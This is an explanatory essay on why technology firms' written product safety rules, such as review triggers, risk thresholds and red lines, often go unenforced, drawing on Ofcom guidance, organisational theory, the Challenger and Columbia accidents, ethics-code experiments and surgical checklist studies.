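# Product safety guidance at technology firms: why written risk thresholds and red lines often go unenforced

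## What product safety guidance documents contain and how they are used

A product safety guidance document sets out a technology firm's safety rules for its own products. It may be a page on the company's internal website, a form with instructions or a long policy. It usually covers the risks a new product may carry, when a team must submit it for review, what it must never do and which safety features it must have. Engineers, product managers, lawyers and safety specialists work from the document while they build, and executives use it to decide whether to launch. Firms seldom publish these documents, and outsiders have mostly read them through leaks and lawsuits after something went wrong. The limits known to the public are therefore disproportionately ones that failed.

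The provisions in product safety guidance documents fall into seven kinds, though firms use different names for them. The table defines each kind and gives an example rule for an invented product, a chat feature that a photo-sharing app wants to add for users aged 13 and over.

| Part | Definition | Rule for the chat feature |
|---|---|---|
| Safety principle | A general statement of what the firm values, with no test for whether anyone met it | "We protect young users." |
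| Review trigger | A condition that obliges a team to submit a product or change for risk review | A team that plans a new feature through which adults can contact users under 18 submits a risk form before it writes any code. |
| Risk threshold | A stated level of risk or capability at which a prescribed action is due | If the text filter flags as sexual more than 5 in 10,000 messages from adults to teenagers during the trial, the team stops the trial and returns to review. |
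| Red line | Something the product or firm must never do, whatever the benefit | The app never recommends a teenager's account to an adult whom the teenager does not know. |
| Baseline feature | A safety feature that every product of a given kind must have before launch | Messages from unknown adults are off by default. |
| Sign-off | The recorded approval of a launch by a named person or body | The head of product and the head of safety each record their approval. |
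| Exception | A recorded permission to launch without meeting a rule | The chief safety officer may waive a baseline feature in writing for up to 30 days. Nobody may waive the red line. |

A risk threshold allows for some harm and sets the level at which the firm must act. A red line prohibits a practice whatever its benefits, so a red line against recommendations to strangers would apply even if they would double the number of teenagers who use the chat. Baseline features are more like ordinary engineering requirements, and a firm can waive one temporarily without abandoning the rule.

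Some of these provisions have official counterparts. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, and its *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) explains a legally binding review trigger. A provider must carry out a new risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. A change that materially affects children very likely counts as significant, as does adding direct messaging, but a very minor or routine change does not. The guidance also contains a table of risk levels for grooming, which works much like a risk threshold. Ofcom normally expects a provider to rate its service high risk if children can use it, other users can message them one to one, and the service meets one further condition, such as prompting users to expand their networks or having profiles that may let others work out who is probably a child. The rating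 then points the provider to particular measures in Ofcom's codes of practice. The invented chat, whose users have profiles full of photographs, would probably rate as high risk even before anyone used it.

### From the risk form to the launch

When a company designs a chat for teenagers, the product manager fills in a risk form in the first weeks, recording who will use the chat, who can contact whom and what could go wrong. The Trust & Safety Professional Association, a body for people who work on abuse and user safety at online companies, calls this a product risk assessment. Product, engineering, research, legal and policy staff contribute to it, weighing each harm by its severity and likelihood and planning how to reduce the risk. The most common abuse, such as spam, is rarely the most severe, so an approach by a predatory adult may be rare and still be the main concern.

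A safety specialist from outside the product team reviews the form. In the invented case, she notices that the design's panel of suggested contacts would show teenagers to adults they do not know. That crosses the red line, so the team removes the panel. The trial then begins, and the filter flags 3 messages in 10,000, which is below the threshold.

Three weeks before launch, the user growth manager objects to the default setting that blocks messages from unknown adults. He argues that it will make the chat look empty, and he wants friends of friends to be able to write to teenagers from the first day. This would break the baseline rule, so the team asks the chief safety officer for an exception. She may refuse, or grant it for 30 days on condition that the team reports every complaint. After that, the head of product and the head of safety each decide whether to sign.

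The strength of the document depends heavily on what it prescribes when one of these people does nothing. If the reviewer has not answered after ten working days, the rule may hold the launch until she does, or it may let the team go ahead. When an exception expires, the default may return automatically, or the exception may stay in place because nobody remembers it. If a signature is missing, the release software may block the feature, or the launch meeting may proceed with a note to collect the signature later. The invented firm always treats silence as a refusal. A launch cannot happen without a review, an unanswered request for an exception lapses, and an expired exception ends automatically. A firm with the same seven rules and the opposite defaults would have a much weaker document, although the two texts might differ by only a few sentences.

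All of this also depends on the document naming someone responsible. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) covers 104 risk assessment records collected from online services in the first year of the new duties. According to *New Year New Risk Assessment*, a summary of the findings by the law firm Katten, 69 of the 104 did not name a person responsible for the assessment. These were records for a regulator, not internal launch rules, and a firm may have someone in charge without writing the name down, but a reader of such a record could not tell whom to ask. The law firm Wiggin describes a case that Ofcom praised, in which a large provider set out its governance structure and its executive team received monthly reports.

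### Testable and untestable rules

A guideline such as "Protect young users" is too vague for a reviewer to check, because a team could claim to meet it by blocking every message from an adult or by adding a page of safety tips. A tester can check a specific rule such as "Messages from unknown adults are off by default" by creating accounts for a 14-year-old and an unconnected adult, then seeing whether a message from the adult reaches the 14-year-old. Two testers will get the same result even if they disagree about whether the chat is safe.

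Guidance statements can be useful even without a test for compliance. *SbD*, the Trust & Safety Professional Association's introduction to "Safety by Design" (addressing harms while a product is still being designed), offers several as guideposts, including "Safety efforts should target prevention". Such a statement can direct a team's attention to a danger that no specific rule covers, but it is poorly suited to stopping a launch because the team can always say it has complied.

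The testable rule also has a weakness, because it covers only what it names. Somebody has to define "unknown", and the product has to know who is an adult. In May 2026 Ofcom announced that Snapchat had agreed to a real counterpart of the invented rule, preventing adult strangers from contacting children by default. Quinn reported in *TikTok and YouTube ‘not making websites safer for children’* that the company also agreed to introduce age checks for all users, so that every British user under 18 would get the protection. The same report gives a reason for pairing the two measures, which is Ofcom's finding that nine in ten children aged 8 to 12 were using services with a minimum age of 13. A child who has registered as a 19-year-old gets an adult's settings, so strangers can write to the child even though the default passes every test.

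### When the product changes and the document does not

A static document is guidance that the firm does not update as the product, its users or its risks change. Suppose the invented chat gains voice messages six months after launch. A review is triggered by a "new feature", but the team regards voice as an improvement to an old one, so nobody fills in a form. The filter reads only text, so voice messages are not counted towards the risk threshold. If adults with bad intentions move from typing to talking, the share of flagged messages falls and the chat appears safer by the firm's own measure.

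Memory creates a different kind of risk. Suppose the app adds an automated helper that stores what teenagers write and uses it in later conversations. Messages from unknown adults are still off, and the app still doesn't recommend teenagers to strangers. But if a girl writes about hurting herself, the helper may bring it up weeks later. No rule governs whether it may do so or how long the app may keep the remark, because the document was written to address risks from strangers rather than from the product itself.

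Ofcom's examples of a significant change do not include voice or memory, but the list is open-ended. Under the guidance, providers should also consider whether a change includes new functionalities or lets users interact differently, which would cover both. A firm could use that wording to define what triggers its own assessments. In a December 2025 bulletin, Ofcom (2025) said it would monitor whether providers assess the risks before making significant changes, and gave new AI functions as an example. Katten reports that many of the first-year records did not indicate how the provider planned to assess new features.

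### What professional and official guidance recommends

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, gives the fullest official advice on when to hold reviews. Its *Embedding safety in internal policies and procedures* suggests a safety review at seven points: when the firm develops the business case, during planning, development and testing, at launch, after launch, and whenever the firm updates or refreshes the platform. For the invented chat, the last two would have brought voice and memory before a reviewer however the trigger was worded. Reviews should involve staff responsible for online safety from across the organisation, including the executive team, and the firm should train employees and contractors in how reviews work. The regulator also recommends tests of unusual behaviour and known abuse techniques, a further test just before launch, and checks by independent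 auditors. In its general principles, it adds that firms should make nominated individuals or teams accountable for writing, evaluating and carrying out user safety policy.

This advice specifies when to hold reviews and whom to invite, but not who may stop a launch. A firm could hold all seven reviews with its executives present, release the product over the reviewer's objection, and still be following the advice.

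The Trust & Safety Professional Association addresses power more directly, describing three stages through which firms mature. At the informal stage, nobody is officially accountable for safety, no risk review or baseline is required, and progress depends on whether safety staff get on well with product owners. At the repeatable stage, planning templates include a safety section, high-risk products must have certain baseline features, and safety teams take part in product reviews, "although not necessarily with veto power". At the mature stage, a product must go through a formal risk review before launch, an auditor can trace how the firm conducted the review, product teams have incentives to build in safety, and a senior executive is accountable for the result.

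The remark about the veto applies only to the middle stage. The scheme is practitioners' advice, not a survey, so it cannot show how many firms withhold a veto from their safety staff. It does show that a firm can have forms, reviews and baseline features, and look to an outsider as if it has a working system, even though the reviewer can only advise. The invented firm goes further by requiring the head of safety to sign, but its risk form would look the same without that requirement.

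### Safety frameworks for AI models

Some developers of advanced AI models publish a related document called a safety framework. It covers severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and sets thresholds together with the safeguards required at each. Safeguards are measures that lower a risk, such as filters, access limits or security controls. The thresholds usually concern what a model can do, so that the developer can act before any harm occurs, whereas the invented chat's threshold counts bad messages that people have already sent. The developer may also publish a system card, or model card, that reports each model's tests and safeguards. Publication lets outsiders compare a release with the written rule, which they can seldom do with an internal launch policy.

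### Enforcement and how it fails

Enforcement means that breaching the document stops a launch or leads to a penalty. Without it, a red line is only a statement of principle. For example, release software can block features that have not been signed off, a company can tie bonuses to completed reviews, and a regulator can issue fines. The eSafety Commissioner recommends that leaders and human resources staff have procedures for employees who do not comply or who file incomplete reports.

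A written limit can fail because the firm does not apply it, because people reinterpret it, or because the firm rewrites it. In the invented chat example, the team would fail to apply the review trigger if it shipped voice messages without filling in a form. It would reinterpret the baseline rule, without changing its wording, if it decided that an adult who shares one contact with a teenager is no longer "unknown". The firm would rewrite the rule if it changed "off by default" to "filtered by default" in the week before launch, and the chat would then comply with the new text.

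Unapplied, reinterpreted and rewritten rules leave different evidence. A rule that nobody applied leaves gaps in the records, which a firm can count. The Trust & Safety Professional Association suggests tracking the percentage of launches that went through a safety risk assessment and the percentage of recommended safety features that the team had built by launch. Reinterpreting a rule leaves the paperwork complete, so an auditor has to read the reasoning in it. Detecting a rewritten rule requires the earlier version of the document.

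An exception belongs in none of these categories, because it leaves the rule in place and records who set it aside. But a firm that renews the same exception every month has in effect changed the rule. Rewriting a rule is not always a failure either, since guidance documents need revision. It matters whether the firm changed the rule before or after it learned that the product would break it, and whether it gave a reason.

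Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a firm ignored a rule or interpreted it loosely. On 6 October 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instants, an Instagram feature in which shared content disappears after it is viewed, before launching it in May. In a statement in NDTV's *UK Regulator Probes Meta's Instagram Instants, 1st Under Online Safety Act*, Meta said it had conducted a risk analysis and briefed the regulator several times before the launch. Ofcom has made no finding. If Meta's account is right, the launch did trigger a review, and the dispute is over whether Meta's analysis was "suitable and sufficient", the legal standard.

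## Theories of why written limits and practice come apart

A firm may ignore, reinterpret or rewrite its own limits for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. A larger fine could deter an executive who knows that a launch breaks the rule, but it would do little to deter a team that believes the product is safe. Sociologists, economists and safety engineers have proposed four main explanations: decoupling, time inconsistency, gradual drift and missing authority. Most of this work is decades old and deals with schools, governments, ferries and spacecraft, so applying it to product launches requires some inference.

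### Decoupling

Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their rules and departments because courts, professions and public opinion expect a responsible organisation to have them. Adopting them brings legitimacy, which in turn brings money, support and some protection from blame, whether or not the rules improve the work. For example, a building needs No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement", because an owner without them risks a charge of negligence.

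Rules that satisfy outsiders are usually general, while each job has its own circumstances, so following the rules closely can be slow and expensive. But the organisation would lose its legitimacy if it dropped them, and inspecting the work closely would only record every departure from them. Managers therefore keep the rules, let staff work as they see fit and avoid measuring the results. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting competently and in good faith. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, since staff often work hard informally to get good results.

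If decoupling explains the gap, firms in the same industry should have similar safety documents but quite different practices. They should adopt the documents when outsiders start asking for them, and collect little data on whether the limits work. The gap should be smaller where outsiders can easily inspect the product. Meyer and Rowan note that customers and governments can examine individual cars, whereas nobody can as easily discredit a high school graduate. A default setting in an app is like the car, because a tester can check it in minutes. The theory would be weaker if firms broke easily checked limits as often as hard-to-check ones, or if firms that adopted rules under outside pressure then welcomed inspectors and stopped launches because of the findings.

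The gap between written limits and practice need not be deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. The 69 risk assessment records that named no responsible person could therefore come from firms that completed them only for appearance, or from firms where nobody knew who was responsible.

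Organizations can also follow a practice without having a written policy on it. In a nationwide panel of law enforcement agencies, Desai (2026) found that agencies were more likely to write a formal community policing policy the more they used the practice, but the link was weaker where competing pressures called for flexibility. The lack of a written rule is therefore weak evidence that a firm takes no precautions.

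A firm can also follow its policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means–ends decoupling, as opposed to the policy–practice decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. The invented chat's block on messages from unknown adults would be an example if most of the children at risk had registered as adults. Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more common kind because outsiders increasingly press organisations to do what their policies say. They expect it to make internal structures more complex, keep organisations in perpetual reform and divert resources from core goals.

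A firm that completes every risk review has closed the gap between policy and practice, but an auditor cannot tell from the completion rate whether the reviews prevented any harm. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly calls for research on corporate social responsibility to shift from asking whether companies carry out their programmes to asking what effect the programmes have.

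### Time inconsistency

A rule that was the best plan in advance can be a bad choice when someone has to apply it. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. The idea comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper about government policy that contributed to their 2004 Nobel Prize.

One of their examples is a flood plain where, for society's sake, nobody should build. If people knew the government would never pay for flood defences there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best option. So they build there, and the government then builds dams.

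The simplest version of the model has two periods. What people do in the first depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period, their earlier decisions are fixed, so a policymaker who picks the best action at that point ignores how the expected policy influenced those decisions. Choosing the best action at each step therefore gives a worse overall result than a binding rule would have, unless the expected policy had no influence on earlier decisions or changing those decisions would not have affected welfare. The argument does not require policymakers to be "stupid or evil".

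A firm that announces a launch limit can face the same problem. Suppose that before developing a product, a firm considers a rule that it will stop the launch if the product crosses a stated risk threshold. All the figures here are invented:

- The chance that the product will cross the threshold is 10%.
- Stopping the launch would cost the firm $20m.
- Stopping would avert an expected loss to the firm of $5.5m, made up of $5m of harm and a 50% chance of a $1m fine.
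- Announcing the rule earns $3m of goodwill from customers, employees and regulators.

If the firm intends to keep the rule, the expected benefit of adopting it is $3m + (10% × $5.5m) = $3.55m. The expected cost is 10% × $20m = $2m. Adopting the rule leaves the firm $1.55m better off, so a sensible board approves it.

If the product then crosses the threshold, the firm already has the goodwill, and the 10% chance has become a certainty. Keeping the rule averts a loss of $5.5m but costs $20m, so the firm is $14.5m better off if it launches. This can happen even if the firm was sincere when it announced the rule and still takes the same view of the danger.

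Stopping would pay only if the $5m of harm plus half the fine came to more than $20m, so the fine would have to exceed $30m. If the fine were certain, anything above $15m would be enough. A loss of trust could have the same effect without a larger fine if breaking the rule cost the firm more than $14.5m in future business.

Outsiders may anticipate this. The table compares three situations with that of a firm that has no rule and always launches, assuming that a launch above the threshold causes the same harm and carries the same risk of a fine whether or not the firm has a rule.

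| What the firm would do at the threshold | What outsiders expect | Expected gain over having no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | It will stop | $1.55m |
| Launch | It will stop | $3m |
| Launch | It will launch | Nothing |

The firm gains most by making a promise that people believe and then breaking it. But if outsiders can work out its incentives, they will not believe the promise, and the firm loses the $1.55m that a credible rule would have earned. It would then benefit from limiting its own ability to break the promise. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggest, for example, a two-year delay before new rules take effect. A firm could similarly require that any weaker threshold apply only to products it has not yet begun developing.

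The same reasoning can apply inside the firm. If product teams expect the chief safety officer to grant an exception, they have little reason to design around a baseline feature. If they ask three weeks before launch, a redesign would be so expensive that granting the exception looks sensible.

With these numbers, adopting the rule is profitable as long as the chance of crossing the threshold is below about 21%, where the expected net cost of stopping equals the $3m of goodwill. If time inconsistency is the cause, firms would be expected to write strict limits for dangers that seem remote and soften them as the dangers come closer. A firm that stopped a profitable launch when it faced no comparable penalty for going ahead would be evidence against this explanation. A defender could reply that the firm must have been protecting its reputation, so a fair test has to estimate the costs before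 anyone knows what the firm decided.

The $5m in the example is only the harm that falls on the firm. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain why companies may underinvest in safety when customers cannot judge a product's risks, or when the harm falls on people who never bought it, such as pedestrians endangered by a car with faulty brakes. Competition makes this worse if being first to market is valuable. But Askell and colleagues note that late entrants often do better than pioneers. They also describe the assumption that companies care only about profit as a worst case, since the people who run them also care about the effects of their products.

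If outsiders would bear another $30m of harm, the total would be $35m, and stopping would be best for society but not for the firm. If they would bear none, launching would be best for both. The example shows why a firm would break its rule, but judging whether the breach is wrong requires a figure for the harm to outsiders.

### Gradual drift

Executives in the numerical example know the product has crossed the threshold. In other cases, the people who approve a launch believe it is safe because their standard for safety has slowly changed.

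The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in 1986 in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Each time, engineers examined damage they had not originally expected, judged it acceptable and recommended flying again, so the next damaged seal looked normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and concluded that the accident came from mistake, not misconduct. Astronomy magazine quoted her as saying that managers did not argue for a launch they knew was risky.

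The shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing. *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, says foam may have come off on every mission. Vaughan writes in *NASA Revisited* that NASA repeatedly classed the problem as an acceptable risk without a proper hazard analysis. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter, so it is not independent support for her theory.

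A run of safe launches can be misleading. If every launch carried a 5% chance of disaster, ten in a row would all avoid it about 60% of the time. The team behind the invented chat could be misled in this way about its threshold of 5 flagged messages in 10,000. If a trial produced 6, the team might attribute the excess to measurement error and launch. If no complaints followed, the team would come to treat 6 as normal, and a later 7 would look like another small variation.

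Vaughan's account mainly concerns what people come to believe, while the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen concentrated on the pressures that shape how they work. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Management pushes staff away from economic failure by demanding efficiency, and staff move away from excessive work by looking for easier methods. They try many small variations, and because both pressures point the same way, these variations gradually move the organisation towards the boundary of safe performance.

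Extra safeguards do not necessarily stop this. When a system has several layers of defence, removing one often has no visible effect, so nobody notices that the safety margin has shrunk. Whether one person's shortcut is safe may also depend on shortcuts others have taken elsewhere. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking combined to cause the accident. Each decision-maker was trying to save money or time in one part of the operation, and none could easily see the whole operation.

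If drift explains why practice departs from written limits, the departures should be small, each close to the one before, and they should accumulate faster when competition or workload increases. A single large breach by people who had written down that the product was unsafe would not fit this explanation, and neither would a safety margin that stayed constant through years of heavy pressure. The evidence for drift is weakened because investigators usually reconstruct these departures after an accident. Firms that never had an accident may have made just as many small departures, so a convincing test would have to include those firms.

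Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could solve the problem, since they work only while someone keeps countering the pressure for efficiency. Wider safety margins may not last either, because people adapt and use them up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and give staff practice working near it. For the chat, that could mean a display that shows how many flagged messages remain before the threshold and lists every change to the filter since the original trial.

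### Missing authority

The person who sees a risk may have no power to stop the launch because someone else controls the release. This explanation has no single founding text, but it follows from Rasmussen's view of risk management as a problem of control. He recommends identifying the people whose decisions affect each hazard, then checking their objectives, the information they have and their ability to act.

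Suppose a safety specialist at the invented firm discovers that the filter cannot read voice messages. She can write a report, but only the head of product can delay the release. The board judges him by the launch date, and he must weigh a certain delay against an uncertain harm. If the firm overrules her often enough, she may stop writing reports, and the firm may then appear to have fewer safety problems.

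If written limits go unenforced because reviewers lack the power to delay a launch, the firm's files should contain clear warnings that those reviewers wrote beforehand. Giving them a veto should also change what the firm releases. It would count against this explanation if reviewers with a veto approved the same products, or if nobody had noticed the danger. Comparing firms is difficult because a firm that grants a veto may already be more cautious, so evidence from one firm before and after such a change would be more useful.

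The Columbia accident shows that missing authority and drift are hard to tell apart. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety personnel stayed silent about the foam and therefore could not provide the "checks and balances" expected of them. If they were silent because they thought managers would ignore them, a veto might have helped. But if they had come to regard foam strikes as normal, they would have had no reason to use it.

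### The case for discretion

A firm can depart from its own rule without doing anything wrong, though all four explanations make it easy to assume otherwise. The people who write a threshold before development do not know what the product will do, how well the tests will work or what alternatives users will have. By launch, the firm knows much more. The economist Stanley Fischer noted that, until 1977, the general argument for fixed monetary rules had an apparent weakness, because a policymaker with discretion could always adopt a desirable policy. Discretion also seemed to offer the freedom to respond when the rule was wrong.

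Suppose the filter flags 8 in 10,000 messages during the chat trial, above the threshold of 5. The rule requires the team to stop, but a reviewer finds that 6 of the 8 come from biology tutors explaining reproduction and only 2 are concerning. Stopping the trial would do little to protect students and would take a useful service away from them. The filter was a poor measure of the danger the rule was meant to limit.

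Rasmussen gives a more general reason for tolerance. People never follow rules to the letter, because rule writers cannot foresee every situation or every other task that staff will be doing at the same time. When civil servants want to disrupt their own offices, they "work to rule", following every rule exactly. Even operators of nuclear power plants repeatedly modify their instructions, and these changes often seem rational given the workload and the time available. After an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a formal rule by following normal practice, so the breach alone is weak evidence that the person acted badly.

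Rigid enforcement can also make the documents worse. Desai's findings on the need for flexibility suggest that a firm that must obey every sentence it writes has a reason to write fewer or vaguer ones. If staff must comply with a rule that does not reduce harm, the result is the means–ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell describe.

Some of this flexibility can be written into the rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as it sets them out in advance. The chat's rule could require the trial to pause when the filter flags more than 5 messages in 10,000. Someone outside the product team would then read the flagged messages, and the trial would resume only if 5 or fewer were genuine. That would have dealt with the biology tutors. It would not cover a situation nobody had imagined, and even Kydland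 and Prescott would allow rules to change quickly in an emergency.

Their argument applies even to an official with perfect information and good intentions, so better knowledge at launch does not fully answer it. A firm's reason to keep a promise depends largely on whether anyone relied on it. If parents let their children join because the app would never recommend them to strangers, they have already made that choice based on the promise, even if the firm later finds that the risk is low. The firm has less reason to keep a threshold that proves wrong if it was an engineer's internal estimate that nobody outside the team had heard of.

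### Telling judgement from pressure

A firm's recorded reasons can help distinguish judgement from pressure. A reason based on judgement should refer to new evidence about the risk, such as the content of the flagged messages. A reason that refers only to the launch date, a competitor or the money already spent suggests pressure. Dated drafts are more informative than a final memo, because staff can write a technical justification after an executive has decided to launch.

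Another way to tell judgement from pressure is to check whether the firm looks for errors in both directions. The reviewer who found the biology tutors was right to read the flagged messages. But if the firm examines the filter only when the count is too high, it will find false alarms and miss the dangerous messages the filter failed to catch. A firm exercising judgement should sometimes tighten a threshold or delay a product that has formally passed. If every correction makes it easier to launch, pressure is the more likely explanation, even if each correction seems reasonable.

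With enough cases, a researcher could compare decisions made at different times before launch. Suppose a firm grants 20% of requests for exceptions made six months before launch and 70% of those made in the last two weeks, although the risks and evidence are similar. The deadline would then explain much of the difference. The researcher would have to account for evidence that arrives late in testing, since later requests may have better support.

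When a firm grants an exception to a written limit, an expiry date, a substitute safeguard and approval by someone who is not responsible for meeting the launch date all suggest that it is still trying to control the risk. The best evidence would be a written record, made before launch, of what the firm expects to happen and what result would make it withdraw the product. If that result then occurs and the product stays on sale, the original exception becomes much harder to defend as a matter of judgement.

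## Experiments, surveys and interviews: whether guidance changes what people do

The most direct way to test whether safety guidance changes what a firm's staff do is to give it to some people and not to others, then compare their behavior. Few researchers have done this with technology workers, so the evidence also comes from laboratory studies of honesty, from hospitals and from practitioners' accounts of their own work.

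### Reading a code of ethics

The closest experiment concerns the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer and chose what to do in 11 situations, or answered that they were unsure. In one situation, they could copy data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office.

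About half the participants, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals.

The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. In a scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who did not. Even this gap was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Among students the shares were 45% and 47%, so the gap among professionals may well be due to chance.

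The comparison group had also received a message about ethics, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to a general statement of values. A code of ethics is also fairly general and does not tell a developer what to build, whereas a rule such as "Messages from unknown adults are off by default" does. Nothing happened to participants who disregarded the code. The result is a reason to doubt that a list of principles will change developers' decisions, but it provides little evidence about specific rules that someone enforces.

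McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where a code of ethics was present, and two that found no significant effect.

One of the 11 situations resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an inspection. When asked afterwards which news stories they had recognised, 19 students mentioned the scandal, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were more willing (p = 0.013). The researchers had not assigned anyone to learn about Volkswagen, so the difference may arise because students who follow such news care more about ethics. Still, teaching developers about past failures seems worth testing separately.

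### Reminders of moral rules

Perhaps people already know the rules and only need to think of them at the right moment. A firm that believes this might put a pledge at the top of its risk form. A well-known experiment by the behavioural researchers Mazar, Amir and Ariely, published in 2008, supported the idea. They asked participants to list either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. The participants then searched grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10. Two participants, drawn at random, would receive $10 for every grid they claimed to have solved.

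Some participants kept their worksheets, so nobody could check their claims. In this group, those who had listed books claimed 4.22 grids on average, and those who had listed commandments claimed 2.77.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a protocol the original researchers had approved. Their main analysis covered 4,674 people in 19 laboratories, and 2,294 of them had the opportunity to cheat. Those who had listed commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than those who had listed books, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. An effect as large as the original is very unlikely under these conditions.

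However, the participants hardly cheated. Among people who had listed books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, compared with 1.16 more in the original study. There was therefore little cheating for a reminder to prevent. The replication removes the best-known reason for believing that reminders help, but it leaves open whether they do when the temptation is strong, as it may be for a team three weeks from a launch.

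### Surgical checklists

Evidence from hospitals covers outcomes instead of stated intentions. In 2009 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item safety checklist for surgical teams. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, Haynes and colleagues reported that year that deaths within 30 days of an operation fell from 1.5% of patients before hospitals introduced the checklist to 0.8% afterwards. Complications fell from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists*, an article on human factors in surgery, puts the reduction in deaths at 47%.

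Hospitals around the world then adopted the checklist, and the Canadian province of Ontario encouraged all its hospitals to use one. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked the province's acute care hospitals when they had started using a checklist, then compared patients' outcomes before and after that date at 101 of them. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports that the comparison covered three months on either side and more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate, initially 0.71%, did not fall significantly, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

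Urbach and colleagues later asked, in the subtitle of *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), whether the checklists were "Overpromised or Underdelivered". The second possibility is that the hospitals adopted the checklist without really using it. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted in an editorial that staff had complied as fully as hospitals claimed, according to The Hospitalist's summary, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon prepares for the first incision and nobody listens. Three months is also a short time to change how a surgical team works.

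Scotland's experience supports the idea that implementation matters. The review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study by Ramsay and colleagues (2019) of all admissions to Scottish acute hospitals between 2000 and 2014. The hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national patient safety programme, and surgical mortality fell by 36.6% in relative terms. Mortality fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is a less likely explanation, but other parts of the safety programme may have contributed.

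Training staff does not reliably produce such results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British study in which orthopaedic staff watched a training video and attended education sessions. Deaths went from 1.9% to 1.6%, which was not a significant change, but with 965 patients the study would probably not have detected even a halving. In an American study of 6,935 patients, hospitals trained, monitored and coached teams. Deaths stayed at about 1%. Wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but this was the only significant change among nine outcomes, so it may have been due to chance.

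Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of a 500-bed hospital in Chile, found that the odds of death were almost 30% lower with the checklist, and suggests that checklists may help most where care has not yet reached a high standard. Before the checklist, Ontario's death rate was already slightly lower than the rate Haynes and colleagues found in their hospitals after introducing it. The two rates are not directly comparable because the patients and operations were different, but even a well-used checklist can prevent few deaths in a hospital where few are avoidable.

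Observers in the operating theatres could help separate these explanations by recording which Ontario teams actually worked through the checklist. Those teams' hospitals should have improved more than the others if poor implementation was the problem, but changed little if care was already good.

### From the operating theatre to the product launch

Surgical teams repeat many of the same steps every day, see many of the bad results within a month, and all want the patient to survive. A checklist mainly protects them from forgetting something or failing to speak up. Product teams launch less often, and the harm may appear much later among people they never meet. Someone who skips a safety review may also do so deliberately, because it would delay the launch. A checklist cannot resolve that conflict unless somebody has the authority and a reason to insist that people follow it.

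For these reasons, a technology firm should not expect its launch checklist to halve serious harm because a surgical checklist once halved deaths. The lesson of Ontario is easier to apply. A firm that orders every team to complete a risk form and counts the completed forms may reach 100% completion without changing any product.

Technology firms have one advantage over hospitals because software can often check whether a product has a required feature, but cannot easily check whether a surgical team really discussed a patient's allergies. For the invented teenagers' chat described earlier, the firm could confirm that the default was on without relying on anyone's word. Before every release, an automated test could send a message from an unconnected adult account and block the release if the message arrived.

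### What AI practitioners report

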